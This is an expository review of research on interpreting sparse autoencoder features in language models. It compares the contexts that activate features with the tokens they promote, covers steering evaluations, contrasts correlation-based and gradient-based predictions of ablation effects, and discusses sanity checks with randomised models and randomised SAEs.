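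The correct token is the one that comes next in the text, even if it is ungrammatical or makes the statement false. In a text that contains "The keys is on the table", the correct token after "keys" is "is", although "are" would be grammatical. Calling a feature one "for incorrect tokens" could therefore mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that it often favours tokens that do not come next, that it is connected with false statements, or that it is connected with grammatical errors.

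### Features that are active before false answers

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate a chat model's true answers from its false ones. They asked Gemma 2B about films, cities and songs, and recorded feature activations just before each answer. They scored each feature by how reliably its average activation differed between right and wrong answers on the type of question where it did worst, then chose the feature with the highest score.

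The chosen feature tended to be more active before wrong answers. On new questions, it had an AUROC of 73.2%, which means that for a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for detecting possible errors, but far from reliable for any one answer.

In ordinary text, this feature is most active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown", and the tokens it promotes also concern things that are unknown. It probably represents uncertainty, which would make it more active when the model lacks the fact it needs. Calling it a feature that promotes false answers would therefore be misleading. The result is a correlation, so to find out whether the feature makes false answers more likely, we would have to remove it and compare the probabilities of the true and false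 answers.

The 73.2% applies only to questions that the model attempts. Ferrando and colleagues left out every question that the model refused to answer, and dropped basketball players altogether because it refused almost all questions about them.

Another experiment in the same study does show a feature causing a false answer. Gemma 2 2B declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born. Turning up a feature that is normally active on names the model recognises made it reply that he was born on August 1, 1994. The label "known entity" fits the feature's contexts, but a reader couldn't predict this effect from it. On average, though, turning up the feature made refusals only slightly less common, even when the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

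### Features for grammatical errors

If language models have features that detect grammatical errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more likely. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested this in six models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. The pairs cover 13 areas of grammar. The researchers selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, removed them as a group, and set three requirements:

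- Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, and by more than when a random group of features is removed.
- Grammatical sentences hardly change.
- The ablation favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

Between 6 and 13 areas of grammar, depending on the model, met the first requirement with statistical significance. Only one area met all three requirements in GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. The table shows some of the GPT-2 results, measured as the change in the log-probability of the whole sentence when the features are removed.

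| Area of grammar | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement ("the keys is") | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these key") | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Filler–gap dependencies (where words such as "who" can stand) | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| Island effects (phrases that a question word can't move out of) | −0.80 | −0.73 |

For subject–verb agreement, removing the features made grammatical and ungrammatical sentences more likely by almost the same amount, so the features seem to affect the probability of sentences in general. For island effects, removing the features made both kinds of sentence less likely. A researcher who tested only ungrammatical sentences would have mistaken the agreement features for error detectors.

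The third requirement is stricter than it sounds because Hardy and Padó compare the two sentences' log-probabilities after the ablation, not how much each one changed. A model that gives the grammatical sentence a much higher probability can therefore fail even if the ablation narrows the gap. Comparing the changes instead, the GPT-2 results favour the ungrammatical sentence in 12 of the 13 areas, though sometimes only by about 0.01. This is weak evidence for some selectivity, especially as the researchers chose the layer that met the most requirements in each area. It doesn't support the idea of clean error detectors, because the grammatical sentences still changed too much in most cases.

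Whole-sentence scores also don't show which tokens' probabilities changed, as a token-by-token check would. A feature that responds to the incorrect "is" in "the keys is" can be active only after the model has read that word, so removing it there can change the probabilities of the words that follow but not of "is" itself.

### Averages and selected tokens

An average effect near zero can come from a feature that does nothing, or from one that helps by 1 nat on half its tokens and hurts by 1 nat on the other half. Reporting the average gain and the average harm separately would distinguish the two cases. Grouping the tokens by type can then show where the feature helps and where it hurts, as it does for Arabic letters and shared punctuation. The share of tokens helped is not enough by itself, since the hedging feature above helps only one token in ten and still lowers the loss.

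It is also easy to miss whether the feature makes the correct next token more or less likely. Liu and Deng ignored the sign of the change, and Cho and colleagues measured it for the feature's own token rather than the actual next token.

We also can't infer the direction of a feature's effect from correlations, because a feature that is more active when the right answer is likely may still lower that answer's probability. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* fitted a straight line between a feature's activation and the log-probability of the right answer, then used it to predict the effect of removing the feature. Among ablations that had any effect, the predicted direction was right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from gradients. This may be partly because the line used activations only at the final position, so it predicted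 no change for features that were active only at earlier positions.

Choosing tokens by their outcome can make almost any feature look good or bad. A feature with random effects would still help half of its tokens, and a list of the 20 it helped most would look impressive. Examining only the model's errors can make a useful feature look harmful. In the example where A follows 70% of the time, the feature hurts at every position where the model's first choice is wrong, even though no other prediction would do better on average. We can avoid both problems by choosing positions based on the context or the feature's activation, before looking at the next token.

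The same bias affects tests that use only tasks the model already gets right. When accuracy starts at 100%, as in the word-pair task of Hoang and colleagues, removing features can't raise it, so we need control groups like theirs to judge the size of a drop. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than log-probability. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60%, its log-probability falls by 0.41 nats, but accuracy doesn't change because the right answer is still the model's first choice.

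## What if the activating contexts and the promoted tokens disagree?

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war. This makes sense if we think of phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But a reader who saw only the contexts would not expect the feature to make a model write about war. Given only the promoted tokens, the same reader would expect it to activate on military history.

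We should expect some disagreement. The next token usually differs from the tokens before it, so a feature that helps predict it will often respond to one thing and promote another. A feature is harder to interpret when its activating contexts and promoted tokens have no obvious connection, or when they match but the feature's real effect is something else.

### Three descriptions and two tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of features from three kinds of evidence:

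- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange uses a measured effect. The researchers held the feature at a high activation on 32 random snippets and averaged the change in each token's logit. The explainer then saw the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication and TokenChange a few runs of the model, while MaxAct needs a large corpus.

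The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average was higher for the first five. This test is lenient, because a description passes even if the feature activates weakly in one of the first five sentences and not at all in the other nine.

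For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature while it continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model read the description and had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions by a fixed amount, so that no set would stand out just because steering had disrupted it more.

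They tested about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models. MaxAct did better than TokenChange and VocabProj on the input test and worse on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. The gap was smaller for features of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, where MaxAct's descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 54.9% for TokenChange's and 56.5% for VocabProj's.

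Using activating texts and promoted tokens together usually worked best on both tests. For the same Gemma features, adding promoted tokens to the activating texts raised the pass rate on the input test by about ten points, to 67%. This seems to conflict with EleutherAI's finding that promoted tokens did not significantly improve scores for predicting activations. The lenient input test may explain the difference, since a longer description gives the writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

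The one exception was for neurons of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, where the best method on the input test used only activating texts. It generated several descriptions and kept the one with the highest simulation score. This method passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best combination.

Output evidence can also help to find activating contexts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as never active. For each, they tried 150 sentences written from its output descriptions and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens it most affected. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, the opening marker followed by a single token was enough. This is less surprising in Gemma than it would be in other models, because its features often promote tokens similar to those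 that activate them. Activating a feature with a single token also doesn't show whether the feature is ever active in ordinary text.

Both output methods describe a feature through tokens, so they may fail for a feature that tracks something like position in the text. VocabProj also does worse on the output test in early layers, where logit weights leave out more of the model's computation.

### How often do the two ends differ?

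Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, like business competition and war. For another 23%, the promoted tokens represented a broader concept than the activating texts did. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

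Liu and colleagues, who found the feature for "in the" across languages, studied the same question with a language-model agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation). For each feature, DAFI proposes what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are connected. It then tests and revises these hypotheses for up to ten rounds.

The input test is stricter than that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. At least 80% of the texts written to fit the description must activate the feature, and at least 80% of texts written as near misses must not. To test the output description, DAFI changes the feature's activation in texts that activate it and measures which logits rise and fall. The score is

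output score = (rises that the description covers − falls that it wrongly covers) / all rises

Suppose a feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the 6 units of increase, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words for describing animals" also covers "fierce", whose decrease is subtracted, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both descriptions pass, since the minimum score is 0.5.

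Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 had descriptions that passed for both the activating contexts and the promoted tokens. Liu and colleagues sorted these 215 features into three classes, with help from a language model. In an equivalent feature, the contexts and tokens express the same core concept. In a shift, the concepts differ but the evidence supports a connection between them. In a break, the evidence supports both descriptions but does not establish a connection.

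| Relation | Share of features | Example: activates on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" and other British English forms |

The activating contexts and the promoted tokens were therefore not equivalent for 70.7% of the features. A label written from contexts can still be accurate for such a feature, because many of the shifts are ordinary continuations. A feature that responds to "get it right" promotes "first" and "attempt", which fits the continuation "the first time", and one that responds to trucks promotes "load" and "freight". The label "trucks" accurately describes when the second feature is active but leaves out the tokens it promotes.

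The exact percentage also depends on how broadly we define a concept. Liu and colleagues count a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as a shift, although we could reasonably describe both ends as legal language. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used different categories and a different method, and found that 59% of descriptions were not similar. Both groups found that the two ends have the same meaning in only a minority of features, at least among those easy enough to describe at both ends.

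It is also hard to tell a shift from a break, because people can easily think of a connection between two ideas after seeing them together. One feature in layer 0 responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which DAFI explains as isolation evoking negative feelings. Two researchers rated DAFI's explanations of the connection for 40 features, and agreed with its automated pass-or-fail decisions in 95% and 92.5% of cases. But people may also accept connections too easily. A useful control would pair each feature's contexts with another feature's promoted tokens and count how often a judge still found a convincing link. Conversely, an apparent break may be a connection that nobody has found yet.

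### When the two ends match but the effect does not

Even when a feature activates on a word and promotes that same word, amplifying it may not make the model write the word reliably. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. The feature activates strongly on "primary", and its five highest logit weights all belong to forms of that word. Amplifying it had no clear effect at low and medium strengths. At a high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", with only an occasional "primary", as if it were continuing from the word "primary".

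Judging from only a few steered texts, the feature seems to represent the current word as "primary", and later layers seem to use this to predict what usually follows. Its logit weights leave out the effect of those later layers, so they show the word the feature represents instead of the word it makes more likely. Agreement between contexts and logit weights is therefore weaker evidence in an early layer of Gemma than in the one-layer model.

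Arad and colleagues use two scores to separate such features from those that do promote their tokens. Both start from the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature and find the token in each that activates it most strongly. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are among the top 20.

For the output score, they turn the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

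(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value for the unsteered model. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, r/V is close to zero, so the score is roughly the increase in probability of the feature's best-placed token. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

A feature in layer 22 shows the reverse pattern. Its highest logit weights are for forms of "hair", but none of these were among the tokens that activated it most strongly, so its input score is 0. Its output score is 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but when the strength was too high, the model repeated "hair".

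Arad and colleagues call features with high input scores "input features" and those with high output scores "output features". A high input score means that a feature's activating tokens match its logit weights, not just that the feature responds to something clear. The feature for business competition could be an excellent detector and still have an input score of zero, because "war" does not activate it.

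They computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero in the first half of each model, and the last third showed the reverse. Both scores were low in the middle, where features may do intermediate work that neither score captures. Few features scored high on both. One that did, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, has forms of "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it produced "lenses", which is further down the list. Like the "primary" feature, it seems to promote what follows its word more than the word itself.

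### Do interpretable features steer better?

The distinction between input and output features matters when someone chooses a feature for steering by its label. AxBench, a public benchmark, tests this kind of steering by giving a steered model ordinary instructions. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

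AxBench's creators found that SAE features did poorly. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and removed the features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

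In Arad and colleagues' experiments, the filter raised the score over their own unfiltered results by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe compares their filtered results with the original ones. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed the filter. Asking the model to mention the concept still worked about twice as well.

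Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result for the output score in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They plotted the steering score against the share of features kept, and compared the areas under the curves. Selection based on DAFI's descriptions gave an area 30.5% larger than selection by output score and 23.2% larger than no selection, so the area for the output score was about 6% smaller than for no selection. An output score from one neutral prompt may not be reliable in every layer and model.

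In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions of the features predicted which texts activated them, and measured steering with AxBench. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42).

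The Kendall rank correlation between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it works for steering was 0.30. This is the share of SAE pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. At 0.30, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or possibly negative among those with more than 500 active features per token.

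The figure compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than an uninterpretable one from the same SAE. For their other main result, Wang and colleagues selected features by how much turning each one up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This selection improved steering in all three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero, so more interpretable SAEs did not gain more from the selection. Interpretability could still affect how well the selected features steer, because an SAE that already steered well had less room to improve in percentage terms.

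There is also evidence that contexts can be a good guide to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature was active. They looked for features with a high share in posts with a particular tag and a low share in other posts, and kept the 50 best matches whose output score was high enough.

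On several of the sites, the chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Performance fell only slightly when Jørgensen and Hansen selected features without the output score. This surprised them, because matching a feature to tags uses only correlations.

These results may be compatible with those of Arad and colleagues. A feature that responds to a single word, like "primary", would be active on few tokens of a post, so this method favours features that stay active throughout a topic. It also keeps only the best matches from a very large number of features and tags. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each feature separately, while AxBench used one strength for all features and so probably underestimated some of them. Their results suggest that carefully chosen contexts can produce a good shortlist,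 but we still have to steer with the shortlisted features to find out which ones work.

### Why correlations do not determine an effect

Researchers often look for features behind a behaviour by checking which activations rise and fall with it across many prompts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that the features scoring highest on this check were not the best choice for steering. It also found that features whose directions were close to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. Ranking features this way can therefore leave out useful ones when the SAE has split one concept into several.

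*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves more generally that a model's outputs at activation vectors that occur in real text need not determine its output at a vector that never occurs. Correlations depend on the outputs at observed vectors, so they may not reveal the effect of an intervention that produces an unobserved one.

Its simplest example has two coordinates that are always equal. Suppose the later layers use only one of them to compute the output. The table compares the two possibilities.

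| Activation vector | Output if only the first coordinate matters | Output if only the second matters |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), observed | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2), observed | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3), observed | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 2), after an intervention | 3 | 2 |

In both cases, the first coordinate is perfectly correlated with the output, and a straight line through the observations has a slope of 1. From this line we would predict that raising the first coordinate from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but if only the second coordinate matters, the real effect is 0. More text would not help if the two coordinates were always equal in it too. Twice the second coordinate minus the first also gives the same three outputs, but under that rule the intervention would lower the output by 1. The observations are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction.

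In a real model, we can settle the question by intervening or computing the gradient, because both use the model's actual computation. The problem is serious when the number of prompts is small compared with the thousands of entries in an activation vector. The study compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven. The differences between eleven vectors span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all the change from the typical steering intervention lay outside those dimensions. A large and varied corpus would span more dimensions, so this part of the problem would shrink.

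A line fitted to natural text can mispredict the effect of changing an activation, because some features occur together and the model's response may be nonlinear. Suppose an activation is equally often −1 and 1, and the output is its cube. The fitted line has a slope of 1, but the cube has a slope of 3 at both points, so a small change in the activation has about three times the predicted effect.

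The gradient is not always more accurate, however, because it describes the effect of a small change, and removing a feature can be a large change. In another of the study's examples, an activation x is equally often 0 and 2, and the output is x²/4. Ablation sets x to 0, which lowers the output by 1 when x was 2 and does nothing otherwise, so the average effect is −0.5. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and predicts this average exactly. The gradient at x = 2 is 1, so the gradient estimate is −2 there and −1 on average, which is twice the real effect.

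### Correlation and gradient predictions in real models

The same study tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing repeated patterns and doing arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the right answer. For small steering steps, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, but the fitted lines greatly exaggerated the effects of steering. For features chosen by a feature-importance method, the typical gradient was 2.8% to 4.6% of the line's slope, depending on the model.

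In the ablations described earlier, gradients predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, and the fitted lines did so in 17% to 35%. The lines used only the final position and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong, so their low scores do not show that correlations usually point the wrong way.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers also fitted lines to averages over all positions, which removed nearly all the predictions of no change. The predicted direction still differed from the gradient's for about 16% of features in Llama and between 34% and 54% in the other models. In those other models, correlations were of little use for predicting whether a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer.

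The researchers then checked which method could find the most influential feature in a list of candidates, meaning the one with the largest response per unit of steering. The table shows how often each method ranked that feature first across 28 combinations of model and task. Picking at random would succeed about 3.3 times.

| Ranking method | Small steps | Steps as large as the maximum activation | Steps five times as large |
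|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 28 | 16 | 5 |

The gradient's advantage at small steps is partly built in, because the researchers computed the gradient on the same prompts they steered. In a separate test, they chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than those chosen by the feature-importance method in 23. The average advantage over the feature-importance method could have come from the choice of tasks.

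### The "Turkish" example

In one example of this difference from the study, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The feature-importance method had selected 39 features for this type of question. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Removing the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much, measured by the length of the edit, as removing the 23rd, but in a direction that hardly affected the answer. The gradient, which reflects both the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it, closely predicted the effect of removing each feature.

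The direction of the effect is also easy to get wrong. When the researchers removed the 23rd-ranked feature, the probability of the right answer rose, so the feature had been making that answer less likely. We might have expected the opposite, because a search had linked the feature to correct answers about languages.

The effect was smaller on the other two prompts in the example. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for a question about Lebanon, and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for one about Italy. None of these ablations changed the model's first choice. The researchers picked the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient-based choice to do better. It shows how a ranking can fail, but the comparison across 28 combinations is much better evidence of how often this happens.

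The Italian prompt also shows a limit of gradients. When the researchers removed ten features at once, the summed gradient estimates predicted that "Italian" would become more likely, but it became less likely. This happened both for the ten features chosen by importance and for the ten chosen by gradient. Estimates that are accurate for single features can therefore give the wrong direction for a group's combined effect, so we need to ablate the group itself.

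### Evidence for detection, explanation and control

How much a disagreement between the two ends matters depends on what we want to use the feature for.

The disagreement hardly matters for detection. A feature that is on in texts about business competition and off elsewhere can detect that topic, whether it promotes "war" or nothing recognisable. Correlations are the right evidence here because detection doesn't involve changing the activation. The important checks are specificity and sensitivity on the kind of text where we will use the detector. The "primary" feature may be a good detector of the word "primary", even though it is a poor tool for making a model write it.

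To explain what a feature contributes to a prediction, we need to know which contexts activate it, which tokens it promotes, and whether it promotes those tokens in those contexts. It is best to test this last point on text where the feature is naturally active, which is where DAFI intervenes. On a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,", the other features that normally accompany it are missing, so its effect may be different. If the explanation of the business feature is right, removing the feature after "the two companies began a bidding" should make "war" less likely, and the feature should be off in an account of a battle. If removing it didn't make "war" less likely, "war" might only be an effect of strong steering. If the feature were active in the account of a battle, it would be a more general feature for conflict.

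To use a feature for control, we need to measure the effect of the intended change, at the intended strength, on prompts we didn't use to choose the feature. Contexts and gradients only help narrow down the candidates, and even gradients are unreliable when we steer a feature at several times its maximum activation. Contexts are more informative about ablation than about steering, because removing a feature changes nothing in a text where it is off, while steering can add it to any text.

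The size of a feature's effect is not enough either, because it doesn't show the direction. Wang and colleagues' method selects for large changes in confidence in either direction, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares feature sets without considering whether the right answer became more or less likely. Someone who wanted Gemma to answer "Turkish" more often would have to remove the 23rd-ranked feature. Turning it up because of its large effect would probably make Gemma give that answer less often.

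## Could a convincing interpretation be an artefact?

The contexts that activate a feature can show a clear pattern for reasons that have little to do with what the language model has learned. The pattern may already be in the text, the SAE may have created it, or the reader may have found a theme that isn't there. Researchers can test for this by removing what the model has learned and checking whether the interpretation disappears.

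*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that findings about neural networks need a similar check against a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism.

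### Features in a random model

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the same numbers but destroyed whatever arrangement training had produced. An SAE trained on the shuffled model still learned features. Many were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these.

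Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, got a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another replaced all but the embedding and unembedding weights in the same way, and the third used the weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, so its input carried no information about the text.

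A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and fuzzing measured how well the descriptions identified active tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version did better.

Both results can hold because a feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe and so scores well. Suppose 90 of a random model's 100 features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the other ten are meaningless and score 0.5. The average is 0.905. A trained model with 40 single-token features at 0.95 and 60 features for more complicated contexts at 0.85 would average 0.89. The random model scores higher, although its only meaningful features respond to single tokens.

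Heap and colleagues found evidence for this difference by using entropy to measure how each feature's activation was spread over tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, meaning that features were active on more varied tokens, but it was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in the same way. Model size may also matter, since the one-layer model is closer in size to the small Pythia models, where the scores did differ.

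Single-token features can arise without training because every occurrence of "file" starts from the same embedding, and a random network still turns similar inputs into similar outputs. More generally, sparse structure in the text can survive random layers because multiplying a sum of a few directions by any matrix gives the sum of those same directions, each transformed by the matrix. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers even seemed to make some inputs sparser.

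Counting the different tokens in a feature's examples helps show whether its interpretation could be an artefact. If a feature activates only on "file", the model may well use it, but its contexts are no evidence that it does. A feature that activates on "the" only in text about machine learning is harder to explain unless the model learned it in training.

### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions:

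- In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when each feature is on.
- In the soft-frozen version, each feature direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the feature directions.

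The table gives results for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has about 74,000 features, of which 160 are active per token on average. Probing is the accuracy with which the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature activations can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

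| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for its baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The test used random negatives, so even a vague label could score well.

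Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this conclusion depends on picking the best baseline for each measure. The soft-frozen baseline does best on editing and the frozen-decoder baseline does best on probing, but no baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The gaps were often small, though, and each comparison used only three training runs.

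The soft-frozen version is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit vector. Training can therefore give it a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature, but 0.6 could be enough for a useful edit. When they raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with other directions, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

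In both decoder versions, the encoder is also trained. Training therefore determines which contexts activate each feature, so finding those contexts interpretable does not show that arbitrary contexts look meaningful. The frozen encoder is a better test of that, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. At that rate, someone browsing an SAE with 74,000 features would still find thousands of persuasive examples.

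Random directions can explain much of the variance in a dataset partly because a different subset can be chosen for each input. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a frozen decoder of random directions as a control on vectors that describe pixels of the Earth's surface. With 16 of 1,024 random directions chosen for each pixel, the control explained 78% of the variance in one set of vectors, while the best fixed set of 16 directions explained 70%. In another set of vectors, the control explained only 53% of the variance, compared with 91.6% for the trained SAE, so how well random directions work depends on the data.

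It also depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and nearly the same average number of active features. The random features were worse than the trained ones at matching related items, for example in libraries of formal mathematics. The control was imperfect, because 11% of its features were never active in the sample used to set its threshold, but the result suggests that the trained SAE's performance did not come from width and sparsity alone.

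The synthetic experiments of Korznikov and colleagues are harder to dismiss because the true features were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

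### Finding the same feature again

We would not expect a feature that was an accident of one training run to appear in another. The Arabic feature's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its match in the second copy of the one-layer model. Across all features, Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so close matches are not limited to a few chosen examples.

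But the two models have the same architecture and learned from the same text, so finding a feature in both doesn't show whether it reflects learned structure or patterns in the text. If two shuffled models each had a feature for "file", those features would be active on the same tokens and correlate almost perfectly. The median match between two shuffled models would be a useful benchmark for the median of 0.72.

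Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that finding the same feature in several SAEs does not validate its interpretation. If the feature that responds to "coff" appeared in every SAE, it could be mislabelled "references to coffee" each time. Matching activations also don't guarantee matching effects, as the Arabic features' weakly correlated logit weights showed.

When two SAEs are trained on the same language model, we can compare their feature directions as well as their activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

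They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but descriptions of the features could still get high detection scores. Comparing directions across training runs can therefore reveal a problem that detection scores don't.

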